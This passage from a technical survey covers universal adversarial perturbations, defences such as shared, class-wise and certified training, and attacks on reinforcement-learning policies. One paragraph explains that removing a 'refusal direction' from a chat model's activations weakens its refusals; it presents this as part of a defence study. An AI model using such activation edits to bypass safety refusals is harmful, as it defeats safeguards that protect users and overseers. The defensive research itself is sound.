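Universal training protects much less when the attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each image. Under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget of 8, the universally trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 17.21% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. Even FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, reduced the universally trained network's accuracy to 37.3%. Accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget could be lower than these figures, but not higher.

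The training objective explains this failure. The algorithm updates δ with gradients averaged over a batch of 128 images, so it never optimizes a perturbation for a single image. A direction that raises the loss on one image and leaves the rest alone adds almost nothing to the average loss. Training therefore does little to make the network less sensitive to that direction, and any resistance to per-input attacks is a by-product.

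The size of this by-product depends on details that barely affect universal robustness. With Adam steps for δ, accuracy under the universal attack was almost the same as with sign steps, but accuracy under per-input PGD was only 2.57%. One plausible reason is that full-budget sign steps fit δ more closely to the current batch, so the network sees a wider variety of perturbations during training. Shafahi and colleagues note that their δ is more accurately described as universal for a minibatch.

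They considered 17.21% encouraging, because per-input training with FGSM takes about as much computation and left 0.0% accuracy under the same attack. But FGSM training is a weak baseline. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the robust accuracy of a network trained with one-step attacks suddenly drops to zero late in training. This probably happened here, since the FGSM-trained network still classified 95.2% of images correctly when attacked with FGSM.

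Hardening also made the network a better source for transfer attacks. When Shafahi and colleagues computed per-input PGD perturbations on it and applied them to four other CIFAR-10 networks, those networks averaged 35.4% accuracy, compared with 74.9% under perturbations from an ordinary network. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, perturbations computed on adversarially trained models also transferred significantly better than those from ordinary ones. A defender who publishes a hardened network may therefore help attackers against other networks.

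### Later tests with other universal attacks

The 91.8% for CIFAR-10 is also an upper limit, because a better search by the attacker could find a perturbation that lowers it. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) independently checked the result in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version and attacked the networks with 2,000 Adam steps at the same budget. A wide residual network with universal training had 94.4% clean accuracy and 89.8% accuracy under attack, close to the original result. On CIFAR-100, universal training gave 76.0% and 71.8%, while PGD training gave 60.5% and 59.8%. PGD training therefore reduced clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, than on CIFAR-10.

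They also found that the protection was uneven across classes. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a universal perturbation lowered accuracy for every class except birds, much as a perturbation of a linear classifier spares the class that the perturbation favours. After training against a single δ, the network's accuracy under attack was relatively low for birds, cats, deer and dogs. Benz and colleagues therefore kept one δ for each class and added to each training image the δ for its correct label, which exposes the network to perturbations in more varied directions.

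With this change, the wide network reached 94.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 94.8% on attacked ones. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy under attack rose from 81.3% with a single δ to 90.4%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that also uses category-specific perturbations and runs the minimisation and maximisation in parallel. According to the survey, this method protects better than earlier ones and takes less computation to train on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

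Metzen and colleagues got far worse results when they varied the attacker's search. They adapted universal training to adversarial patches covering about 14% of the image and tested it on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. The network classified 49% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 41% when the attacker began the search from a random patch, but to 9% when the attacker began from a piece of a real image. Accuracy was 15% against patches restricted to low frequencies and 12% against patches computed on other models.

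These results are for patches on a different dataset, so they do not refute the CIFAR-10 figures for universal perturbations. But the CIFAR-10 figures come from a narrower set of searches.

Metzen and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A single perturbation can get stuck in one region of attacks, and the network then learns to resist only that region, even though δ keeps changing. Their method maintains 1,000 patches, each with a random target label. Before each weight update, it refines a chosen patch with five gradient steps. The one-step update of Shafahi and colleagues is a special case of this procedure.

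With the full method, accuracy under the worst attack was 53%, and clean accuracy was 59%, higher than with ordinary training. Accuracy under the worst attack fell to 45% with one gradient step instead of five, and to 23% when the patches started from random noise instead of pieces of real images. The variety of perturbations evidently matters at least as much as how often they change.

Testing newer attacks on undefended networks is of little use for this problem, because those networks already fail completely. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), several universal attacks reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.4% to about 10%, the level of random guessing. The attack of Shafahi and colleagues had already done as much in 2018. Differences between attacks show up only on hardened networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*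 tested its universal attack on such networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Existing defences made the attack less successful but did not stop it completely, and it still outperformed the older attacks in the comparison.

Universal training still has a good reputation. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a defence that scales to ImageNet but does not test it. Sun and colleagues come closer to a new test, but they compare their method with per-input fine-tuning and stored perturbations, not with the algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues. The 2021 patch experiments by Metzen and colleagues therefore remain the most direct evidence of how well universal training works against an attacker who searches harder, although patches differ from the faint perturbations it was designed for.

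The comparison by Sun and colleagues shows that per-input training can still be a strong defence against universal attacks. TRADES, a well-known form of it, averaged 81.6% accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Short fine-tuning with PGD did much worse, with 29.5% accuracy under attack and a drop of 16.8 points on clean images.

Their own defence, which fine-tunes the network on low-entropy images, had cut the success rate of targeted attacks to about 3%, but those attacks used perturbations computed before the fine-tuning. When they computed new perturbations for six of the fine-tuned networks, the success rate rose to 23.6% on average and 40.9% on one network. The six networks' accuracy under attack fell from about 67% with the old perturbations to 48.6% with the new ones.

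## Between per-input and universal robustness

Per-input training can protect well against universal perturbations, but universal training gives little protection against per-input ones. Comparing the losses that the two methods minimise explains this asymmetry and reveals a range of intermediate attacks, in which groups of images share a perturbation.

### A scale of risks

Mummadi and colleagues define three average losses, which they call risks:

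$$R_{\text{clean}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{uni}}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{input}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For every network, the clean risk is at most the universal risk, because the universal attacker can choose δ = 0. The universal risk is at most the per-input risk, because a per-input attacker can use the universal δ on every image and then improve on it for some. A low per-input risk therefore guarantees a low universal risk, but the converse does not hold.

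To fill in the scale, split a batch of d images into groups of s, and let each group have its own perturbation. With s = 1, this is the per-input attack, and with s = d the whole batch shares one δ. Each doubling of the group size lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged:

$$R_{\text{input}}=R^{(1)}\ge R^{(2)}\ge R^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge R^{(d)}\ge R_{\text{uni}}$$

The chain holds because an attacker can always perturb two groups of s images with the perturbation for the merged group of 2s, but can also use a different one for each. The last inequality applies the same argument to batches, since a universal attacker needs one δ for all of them. Training uses PGD to approximate the worst perturbation, so the chain is reliable only if PGD comes close to it. On any single batch, the argument also requires each larger group to be made up of two smaller ones.

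### Why a shared perturbation does less harm

A linear classifier with two equally common classes shows how much per-input and universal robustness can differ. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of its score f(x). The margin, y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose every image has a margin of 1 and the attacker can shift any score by at most 0.5. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is then 0.313 on clean images.

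A per-input attacker lowers the score of each +1 image and raises the score of each −1 image. Every margin falls to 0.5, and the mean loss rises to 0.474. A universal attacker has to shift all scores the same way. Lowering them by 0.5 reduces the margins of class +1 to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.474. It also increases the margins of class −1 to 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.201. The mean loss is then 0.338, which is 0.024 above the clean loss, compared with an increase of 0.161 under the per-input attack.

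The universal attack raises the mean loss only because the loss is curved. If it were a straight line, the harm to one class would cancel the benefit to the other. Halving the largest shift to 0.25 therefore cuts the universal increase to about a quarter (0.006), but the per-input increase only to a little under half (0.074).

Random groups fall in between. A small group often has more images of one class than of the other, and the attacker can push against the more common class.

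| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss under attack | 0.474 | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.338 |

These differences affect clean accuracy because a network often has to lose useful but fragile features to become less sensitive. When the attack adds little to the loss, training does little to remove them. The effect depends on balanced classes, however. If 90% of the images belonged to one class, the universal attacker could choose a perturbation that raises the loss on that class and reach a mean loss of 0.447, close to the per-input figure.

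### Shared adversarial training

Minimising the universal risk directly would require a new search over many images before every weight update. Mummadi and colleagues minimise the risk for groups instead, which they call shared adversarial training. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Split the images into groups of s, and start each group with a random perturbation.
2. Compute the loss gradient for every perturbed image, average the gradients within each group, take a sign step and clip the result to the budget. Repeat this a few times.
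3. Update the weights to reduce σR⁽ˢ⁾ + (1 − σ)R_clean, where σ sets the weight given to robustness.

As in universal attacks, a cap on the loss stops one image from dominating its group. Mummadi and colleagues set the cap at −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, so the attacker gains nothing from pushing the correct label's probability below 20%.

Sharing perturbations adds no computation, because per-input training computes the same number of gradients. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds with either method, 3,118 seconds with the stored perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and 3,840 seconds with the fictitious play of Pérolat and colleagues. The alternating algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues should still be faster, because it computes one perturbation gradient per update, while shared training computes four.

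Increasing s reduces the perturbations' overfitting to their groups and brings the training loss closer to the universal risk. In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10, raising s beyond 64 brought little benefit. Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ budget, on the 0–255 scale, at which their universal attack caused errors on 75% of images. A better attack might need a smaller budget, so these figures are upper limits on robustness.

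| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| Shared, s = 64, mild settings | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| Per-input (s = 1) | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| Shared, s = 8 | 90.1% | 36.6 |
| Shared, s = 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |

Adversarial training of any kind provides most of the improvement over ordinary training. At the same clean accuracy, training with groups of 64 raises the required budget about 5 grey levels above that of per-input training, while groups of 8 add little or nothing. Per-input training with stronger settings raised the required budget to as much as 95.6, but clean accuracy fell to 64%.

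On 200 ImageNet classes, an ordinarily trained network had 77.6% clean accuracy, and attacking it required a budget of 8.4. Training with groups of 32 raised the required budget to 14.9 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 at 72.7% accuracy. The advantage over per-input training was less clear than on CIFAR-10. Per-input training reached 23.9 at 71.8% accuracy, and the two methods were about level at 75%. A lead of two or three grey levels means little because the measurements are noisy. In one series with groups of 32, raising the training budget from 6 to 8 lowered the measured robustness from 17.4 to 12.7.

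The difference was much larger in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Mummadi and colleagues used the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes and attacked with perturbations meant to make the network output the labels of one fixed scene for any image. An attack succeeded if 95% of the pixel labels matched that scene. They fine-tuned one network with per-input training and another with shared training, and chose settings so that both scored about 45% on clean images, down from 49.3% before fine-tuning.

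| Segmentation training | Budget needed, per-input attack | Budget needed, universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Per-input | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared, s = 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Compared with per-input training, shared training nearly doubled the budget that a universal attacker needed and roughly halved the budget that a per-input attacker needed. The training budget was 30 for the shared network and 8 for the per-input network. This difference fits the linear example, since a shared perturbation does less harm and the defender can therefore train on larger ones for the same loss of clean performance.

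Mummadi and colleagues suggest a reason for the trade-off. A per-input perturbation can weaken existing structure in an image, such as the edges of windowsills, and can also add structure from another scene. A universal perturbation can only add structure, because the attacker doesn't know the image in advance. Training on shared perturbations therefore mainly teaches the network to ignore added structure. At a budget of 111.7, the target scene is plainly visible in the perturbed image.

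### Grouping images by class

Inputs can also be grouped by label. The class-wise training of Benz and colleagues keeps one perturbation for each class, so its risk lies between the universal and the per-input risk. In the linear example, this removes the attacker's dilemma, because one perturbation can lower the scores of class +1 while another raises those of class −1. The mean loss returns to 0.474. Real images of a class differ from one another, so in practice a class-wise attack is weaker than a per-input one.

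Benz and colleagues computed such perturbations for an ordinary ResNet-18, a small residual network. Accuracy fell to around 10% or lower in every CIFAR-10 class, including birds, which a single universal perturbation had spared. Choosing among these perturbations requires the correct label, which an attacker rarely knows but the defender has during training. A single backward pass gives the gradients for the weights and all the class perturbations, so training against them adds little computation.

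Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against class-wise perturbations, a harder objective than training against a single δ, raised accuracy under universal attack from 88.5% to 93.0% and lowered clean accuracy only from 93.7% to 93.6%. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only 1.4 points. One possible reason is that with 100 classes a batch contains few images of each, so the gradient for each class's perturbation is noisier.

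### Repairing a trained network

Democratic Training, the entropy-based defence of Sun and colleagues, fine-tunes a finished network. It applies a softmax to the activations of a late layer, which turns them into positive numbers pₖ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The method starts from a clean image and takes gradient steps within the budget to lower H, which concentrates the activity in fewer neurons. It then trains the network on a weighted sum of the losses on the altered and clean images, with the correct labels for both. The perturbations are per-input, but they are designed to reproduce a side effect of universal attacks rather than to maximise the loss, so the chain of inequalities gives no guarantee here.

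The repair needs at most 5% of the training images and took 7 to 36 minutes per network. Sun and colleagues designed it for attacks that aim at a chosen label, and it works less well against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. The success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 91% to 30% on average, but was still 56% on VGG-19. These attacks did not show the clear drop in entropy that the method relies on.

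Sun and colleagues also tried to evade the defence with an attack that kept the entropy high. Perturbations computed this way on the original network succeeded on at most 0.1% of images with a repaired ResNet-50. An ordinary attack computed on the repaired network succeeded on 11.5%, so access to the new weights helped the attacker more than knowing about entropy did.

Language models can also be trained against a shared perturbation, applied to the activations that one layer passes to the next instead of to pixels. Per-input versions of this training search for a harmful change for each prompt. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace this search with a single direction for all prompts. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Removing it makes a chat model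 less likely to refuse, so they remove it during training and teach the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. As with images, resistance to one shared change does not guarantee resistance to changes fitted to a single prompt.

### Filters and detectors

Other defences add components without changing the classifier's weights. One places a small network in front of the classifier to correct perturbed images, and another adds "shadow" classifiers that detect and reject them. Mummadi and colleagues object that both assume an attacker who doesn't know about the added component. An attacker who does can treat the component and classifier as one large network and compute a perturbation against it. For a universal attack, the attacker has to do this only once.

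Sun and colleagues compared four defences that filter images or internal features. Selective feature regeneration, which adds units that repair vulnerable features, cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 1.1%, but accuracy under attack was only 46.8%. Two methods that limit the size of the feature vectors left the success rate at 56% and 62%. DensePure, which repeatedly removes noise from the image and takes a majority vote, reached 80.2% accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and slowed every prediction. They describe no attack tailored to any of the four, so these results may overstate how well the defences work. More generally, Benz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that later attacks had broken most defences and detectors, and that adversarial training was the only defence they knew of that strong white-box attacks had not broken.

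### Certified guarantees

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's worst-case accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within the budget can push accuracy below a given level. The simplest certificate counts the images for which provably no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. This count is also valid for universal attacks, because the universal attacker is weaker than the per-input one, but it can be far too pessimistic.

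In the linear example, suppose the attacker can shift scores by up to 1.5. Every image then has a perturbation that flips its label, so a per-input certificate covers none of them. But any shift that flips class +1 moves class −1 further from the boundary, so no universal perturbation can push accuracy below 50%. Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that a method can prove such a result only if it considers the images together rather than one at a time.

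Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, developed the first general method for this. An exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so they begin with a simplification. For each image i and each wrong label j, they replace the network's nonlinear units with straight-line bounds and obtain a guarantee that is linear in δ: the correct label's score exceeds that of j by at least aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ. A per-input certificate would now minimise this expression separately for each image. Zeng and colleagues instead look for the one δ that leaves the fewest images certified:

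$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{j\neq y_i}\big(a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}\big)>0\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the guarantee is positive for every wrong label and 0 otherwise. Zeng and colleagues solve this as a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of these variables grows with the number of images and classes but not with the size of the network. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 100 images per run. The budgets in the table are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

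| Network and training | Budget | Certified accuracy, images separately | Certified accuracy, images jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer, ordinary | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| MNIST, four-layer, PGD | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller residual, PGD | 1/255 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller residual, PGD | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger residual, PGD | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

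Joint certification never does worse, but it can't make up for loose linear bounds. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it raised certified accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% at a budget of 1/255. At 3/255, neither method certified any images, probably because the bounds had become too loose.

A certificate for 100 images doesn't immediately cover new ones. Zeng and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of n images, the network's accuracy on the whole population under any universal perturbation is at least the certified accuracy minus t, where t solves

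$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}$$

At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. The proof has to account for only one sampling error because the worst δ for the population doesn't depend on the sample. With 1,000 images, this method certified that the four-layer MNIST network has more than 84.7% accuracy at a budget of 6/255.

Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image separately and link the images only through δ. Banerjee and Singh also choose the bounds jointly. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input x if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the line αx is a valid lower bound for any slope α between 0 and 1. For two images, their method adjusts the slopes and a weight λ to try to show that

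$$\lambda\,m_1(\delta)+(1-\lambda)\,m_2(\delta)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ within the budget}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are lower bounds on the two margins. If the weighted average is never negative, the two bounds can't both be negative, and so no single δ fools the network on both images. In the linear example, a shift of t changes the margins of two images from opposite classes to 1 + t and 1 − t. Their average is always 1, which proves the point at once.

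Another way to tighten bounds is to split the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bound each case separately. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) credits the RABBit verifier with an early use of this for universal perturbations. The paper argues that splitting on the difference between a unit's values in two runs of the network is more effective, though its own method certifies a different property, global robustness.

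Per-input certified training makes networks easier to certify by penalising loose bounds around each image, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, preserve more of that accuracy by using the fact that a perturbation harming only one image is not a universal threat. They prove a second chain of inequalities for the worst loss from perturbations that fool the network on at least k images. This loss falls as k grows, but stays above the universal loss as long as the worst universal perturbation fools the network on at least k images.

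CITRUS is based on k = 2. It computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, adds each one to every other image in the batch, and trains on bounds over a small box around each result. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, also adding each image's own perturbation lowered clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and barely changed certified accuracy. The boxes only approximate the perturbations that matter, so the guarantee comes from checking the network after training.

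| CIFAR-10 training, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, universal |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, per-input certified | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| Per-input PGD | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal, single δ | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Universal, class-wise | 94.9% | 1.5% |

Xu and Singh certified groups of five images and averaged the results, which gives a lower bound for the whole test set. CITRUS has almost 11 points more clean accuracy than SABR and less than two points lower certified accuracy, but it took about 20 hours to train instead of four. The near-zero figures for the last three methods mean only that the bounds are too loose to rule out successful attacks on those networks. For class-wise training, the known attacks and certificates show only that worst-case accuracy is between 1.5% and 94.8%.

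## What a universal perturbation means for a policy

A policy's actions affect its later observations, so the definition of an attack has to cover a whole episode, and the harm is the return the policy loses.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to the Markov decision process. The adversary is a function ν that replaces each state s with a false observation ν(s). It has to pick this observation from a set B(s), such as everything within a budget ε of s. The policy π acts on the false observation, but the reward R and the next state depend on the true one. The value of the policy under attack is therefore

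$$\tilde V_{\nu}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi\big(a\mid\nu(s)\big)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_{\nu}(s')\Big]$$

They assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. An FGSM attack on a trained policy meets this assumption because the same input and weights always give the same perturbation.

A universal perturbation is the special case ν(s) = s + δ, with one δ for every state. When the policy receives images, s is the network's whole input at one step. If that input is a stack of four frames, the attack adds δ to each frame, so the whole input still changes in the same way at every step.

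The ordering of clean, universal and per-input risk has a counterpart for policies, because every universal perturbation within the budget is one of the maps that the adversary may choose. For every state s,

$$\min_{\nu}\tilde V_{\nu}(s)\;\le\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\tilde V_{s+\delta}(s)\;\le\;V(s)$$

where the middle term is the value under the worst universal perturbation and V(s) is the value without an attack. A universal perturbation can thus never lower the return more than the best state-dependent adversary does, and a guarantee against that adversary also holds for every δ.

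The gap between the two can be large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a process with three states, where the best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. Their adversary presents state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the policy always takes the wrong action and its return is zero. If the states are the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, this attack adds 1 in the first state and subtracts 1 in the second, which no single δ can do.

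They also proved a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V_{\nu}(s)\big]\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}$$

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward, and D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. For a single δ, B(s) can contain just the observation s + δ, so only the change that δ makes to the policy matters.

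Even then the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max, but no attack can lower the discounted return by more than 200 times R_max. The bound is informative only if δ changes the action probabilities by about 1% or less in every state. If a policy always takes its top-ranked action, changing that action in a single state gives a distance of 1.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats finding the worst state-dependent adversary as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the adversary's action is the false observation and its reward is minus the agent's. If the policy has no memory, this problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. With discounted returns and no time limit, it has an optimal solution that depends only on the current state, so the adversary gains nothing by also varying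 its perturbation with time or history. A universal attack on a memoryless policy is therefore weaker because δ has to be the same in all states, not because it is constant over time.

### Perturbations that change slowly

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, define a range of attacks between the constant and the freely varying. A sequence of perturbations δ₁, δ₂, … is temporally coupled if

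$$\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

The second condition limits how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next. If ε̄ = 0, the perturbation is a constant δ for the whole episode. This is the universal case if the attacker must also use the same δ in every episode. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second condition has no effect, because two perturbations within the budget never differ by more than 2ε.

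A larger ε̄ only adds options for the adversary, so the worst possible return cannot rise. In practice, though, the attacks people find may do less damage as ε̄ grows. When Liang and colleagues trained adversaries against WocaR-PPO, an earlier hardening method for simulated robots, an ε̄ of 0.02 worked well, and adversaries with looser limits did less damage. They suggest that a smaller search space makes a strong attack easier to find. Values close to zero, which keep the perturbation nearly constant, also weakened the attack.

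A second reason for coupling is that a steady push in one direction may unbalance a robot more easily than alternating pushes. Whether it does depends on how the policy reacts to errors.

### From fooling ratio to return

The closest counterpart of the fooling ratio is the share of steps on which δ changes the action. It is a poor measure of harm, since many changed actions don't affect the return and a few reduce it greatly. In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues with state-dependent perturbations, an attack that maximised the change in action cut the return of a simulated four-legged robot from 5,687 to 1,759. An adversary with the same budget, trained to minimise the return, reduced it to −872.

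An attacker who has a critic can estimate which errors would reduce the policy's return, but the usual action-value function Q(s, a) assumes that the policy observes correctly from the next step on. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) point out that Q therefore captures only the one-step effect of a perturbation, in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*. A universal perturbation is present at every later step too, so the attacker needs a value function that assumes the attack continues.

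A policy can also be vulnerable without any error in a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues solved a small grid world exactly, using a table instead of a network, and let the adversary shift the observed position by one cell. The agent always reached its target without an attack, but repeatedly ran into a trap under the best attack, because its policy was optimal only for correct observations. Nakanishi and colleagues compare this to choosing between a short route over a narrow bridge, which is better in clear weather, and a longer route over a wide bridge, which is better in fog. The best action can depend on how far the agent can trust its observations, whereas a tampered image of a cat should still get the label "cat".

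The definition for classifiers also relies on a fixed distribution of images, μ. For a policy, δ changes the actions, which in turn change the distribution of later observations. An attacker who fits δ to recordings of clean episodes has data only from states the policy visits when it isn't attacked. Once δ causes errors, the agent reaches other states, where the same δ may do more harm or none. The attacker can record the attacked episodes, fit δ again and repeat. On ImageNet, perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them, but both sets of images came from the same distribution, so this is only weak evidence that δ would keep working in the states an attacked policy reaches.

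### How errors add up over an episode

Suppose that δ causes a wrong action on 2% of steps, and an episode has 200 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 0.98$$

This makes a small error rate look fatal if one error is enough to fail. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Successive observations are usually similar and δ is identical, so a policy that errs at one step will probably err at the next. If the errors come in blocks of 20 steps, with each of the ten blocks in an episode having a 2% chance of being wrong throughout, the error rate is still 2%, but only 18% of episodes contain an error. On the other hand, agents often recover from a single mistake. Suppose that failure takes ten wrong actions in a row:

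| How the errors occur, at 2% of steps | Episodes with at least one error | Episodes with ten errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 98% | practically none |
| In blocks of 20 steps | 18% | 18% |
| All in the same few episodes | 2% | 2% |

Independent errors are by far the worst under the first criterion and harmless under the second. The error rate per step is a poor predictor of failures unless we also know something about how errors cluster and how many the agent can absorb. The rate can also change during an episode, because the 2% may not hold once the agent leaves the states where the rate was measured.

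Without correction, errors that share a direction also accumulate faster than errors in random directions. If each error moves a vehicle 1 cm sideways, 100 errors to the same side move it 1 m, while 100 errors to random sides typically move it about 10 cm. Most policies correct their position, however, and in that case a constant perturbation is not always the most harmful.

### A control example

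Take an agent that has to keep its position x at zero. Its action u moves it directly, so the next position is x′ = x + u. It observes x + δ and moves back by k times what it observes:

$$u=-k(x+\delta),\qquad x'=(1-k)\,x-k\delta$$

Without an attack, x shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2. A constant perturbation δ moves the resting point to x = −δ for the same values of k, because the agent's reading there is zero and it applies no correction.

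If δ can vary with time and the agent starts at zero, its position after t steps is

$$x_t=-k\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}(1-k)^j\,\delta_{t-1-j}$$

For k up to 1, the weights k(1 − k)ʲ are never negative and add up to at most 1. The position is then, apart from its sign, no larger than a weighted average of past perturbations, so it can't exceed ε. A time-varying attack does no more harm in the long run than a constant one. For k above 1, the weights alternate in sign. An attacker who alternates the sign of δ makes all the terms add up, and the distance from zero approaches

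$$\frac{k}{2-k}\,\varepsilon$$

which is 3ε for k = 1.5. The following positions are for perturbations of size 1:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, constant | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1 |
| k = 0.5, alternating | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.31 | −0.34 | ±0.33 |
| k = 1.5, constant | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.13 | −0.94 | −1.03 | −1 |
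| k = 1.5, alternating | −1.50 | 2.25 | −2.63 | 2.81 | −2.91 | ±3 |

The cautious agent averages out the alternating attack but not the constant one. The agent with k = 1.5 overshoots zero at every correction, and the alternating attack enlarges each swing. If the reward is −x², tripling the distance from zero multiplies the loss at each step by nine. Liang and colleagues' intuition about steady pushes therefore holds for agents that correct gently but not for those that overcorrect.

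An adversary can produce the alternating attack without tracking time, by adding ε when x is zero or positive and subtracting ε when x is negative. The attack is therefore a fixed map of the state, as the result on memoryless policies requires. The constant attack is weaker at k = 1.5 because it has the same sign on both sides of zero.

The L∞ gain, or peak-to-peak gain, is the largest output peak that any input of peak size 1 can cause. *Interval peak-to-peak observers for continuous- and discrete-time systems with persistent inputs* (2015) defines it for linear systems. In the example, it is 1 for k up to 1 and k/(2 − k) for larger k. The static gain is the response to a constant input. According to *Distributed Control of Positive Systems* (2012), it determines the worst-case gains of positive systems, in which nonnegative inputs and starting values never lead to negative outputs. *Robust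 stability and stabilization of uncertain linear positive systems* (2012) gives the corresponding formula for the L∞ gain. With −δ as the input, the agent in the example is a positive system exactly when k is at most 1, so the equality of constant and time-varying attacks for those k reflects a general property of positive systems.

Some policies are even less sensitive to constant perturbations. If a policy estimates velocity by subtracting one position reading from the next, a constant δ cancels out, but a perturbation that varies over time can change the difference by up to 2ε.

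A universal perturbation of an image is less restricted than the example suggests, because the same change in pixels can alter what the network infers in different ways for different images. The same pattern could make a network place the ball in Pong too high on one side of the screen and too low on the other. The effect on the policy would then vary with the state, giving the attacker back some of the freedom lost by using a single δ.

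### Whether memory defeats a constant perturbation

Schott and colleagues credit recurrent policies with some resilience to perturbations of single frames. Memory might also help against a perturbation that never changes, by letting the policy work out δ and subtract it. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives this idea some support. Once the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable decision process, where past observations are useful. For the grid world, they computed a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against the fixed adversary.

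The solver that computed this policy had a model of the adversary, though. If a defender knew a universal perturbation in advance, the policy could subtract it and would need no memory. Whether a policy can discover an unknown δ from its own observations is a harder question.

In the system x′ = x + u, it can't. Let y = x + δ be the reading. The next reading is

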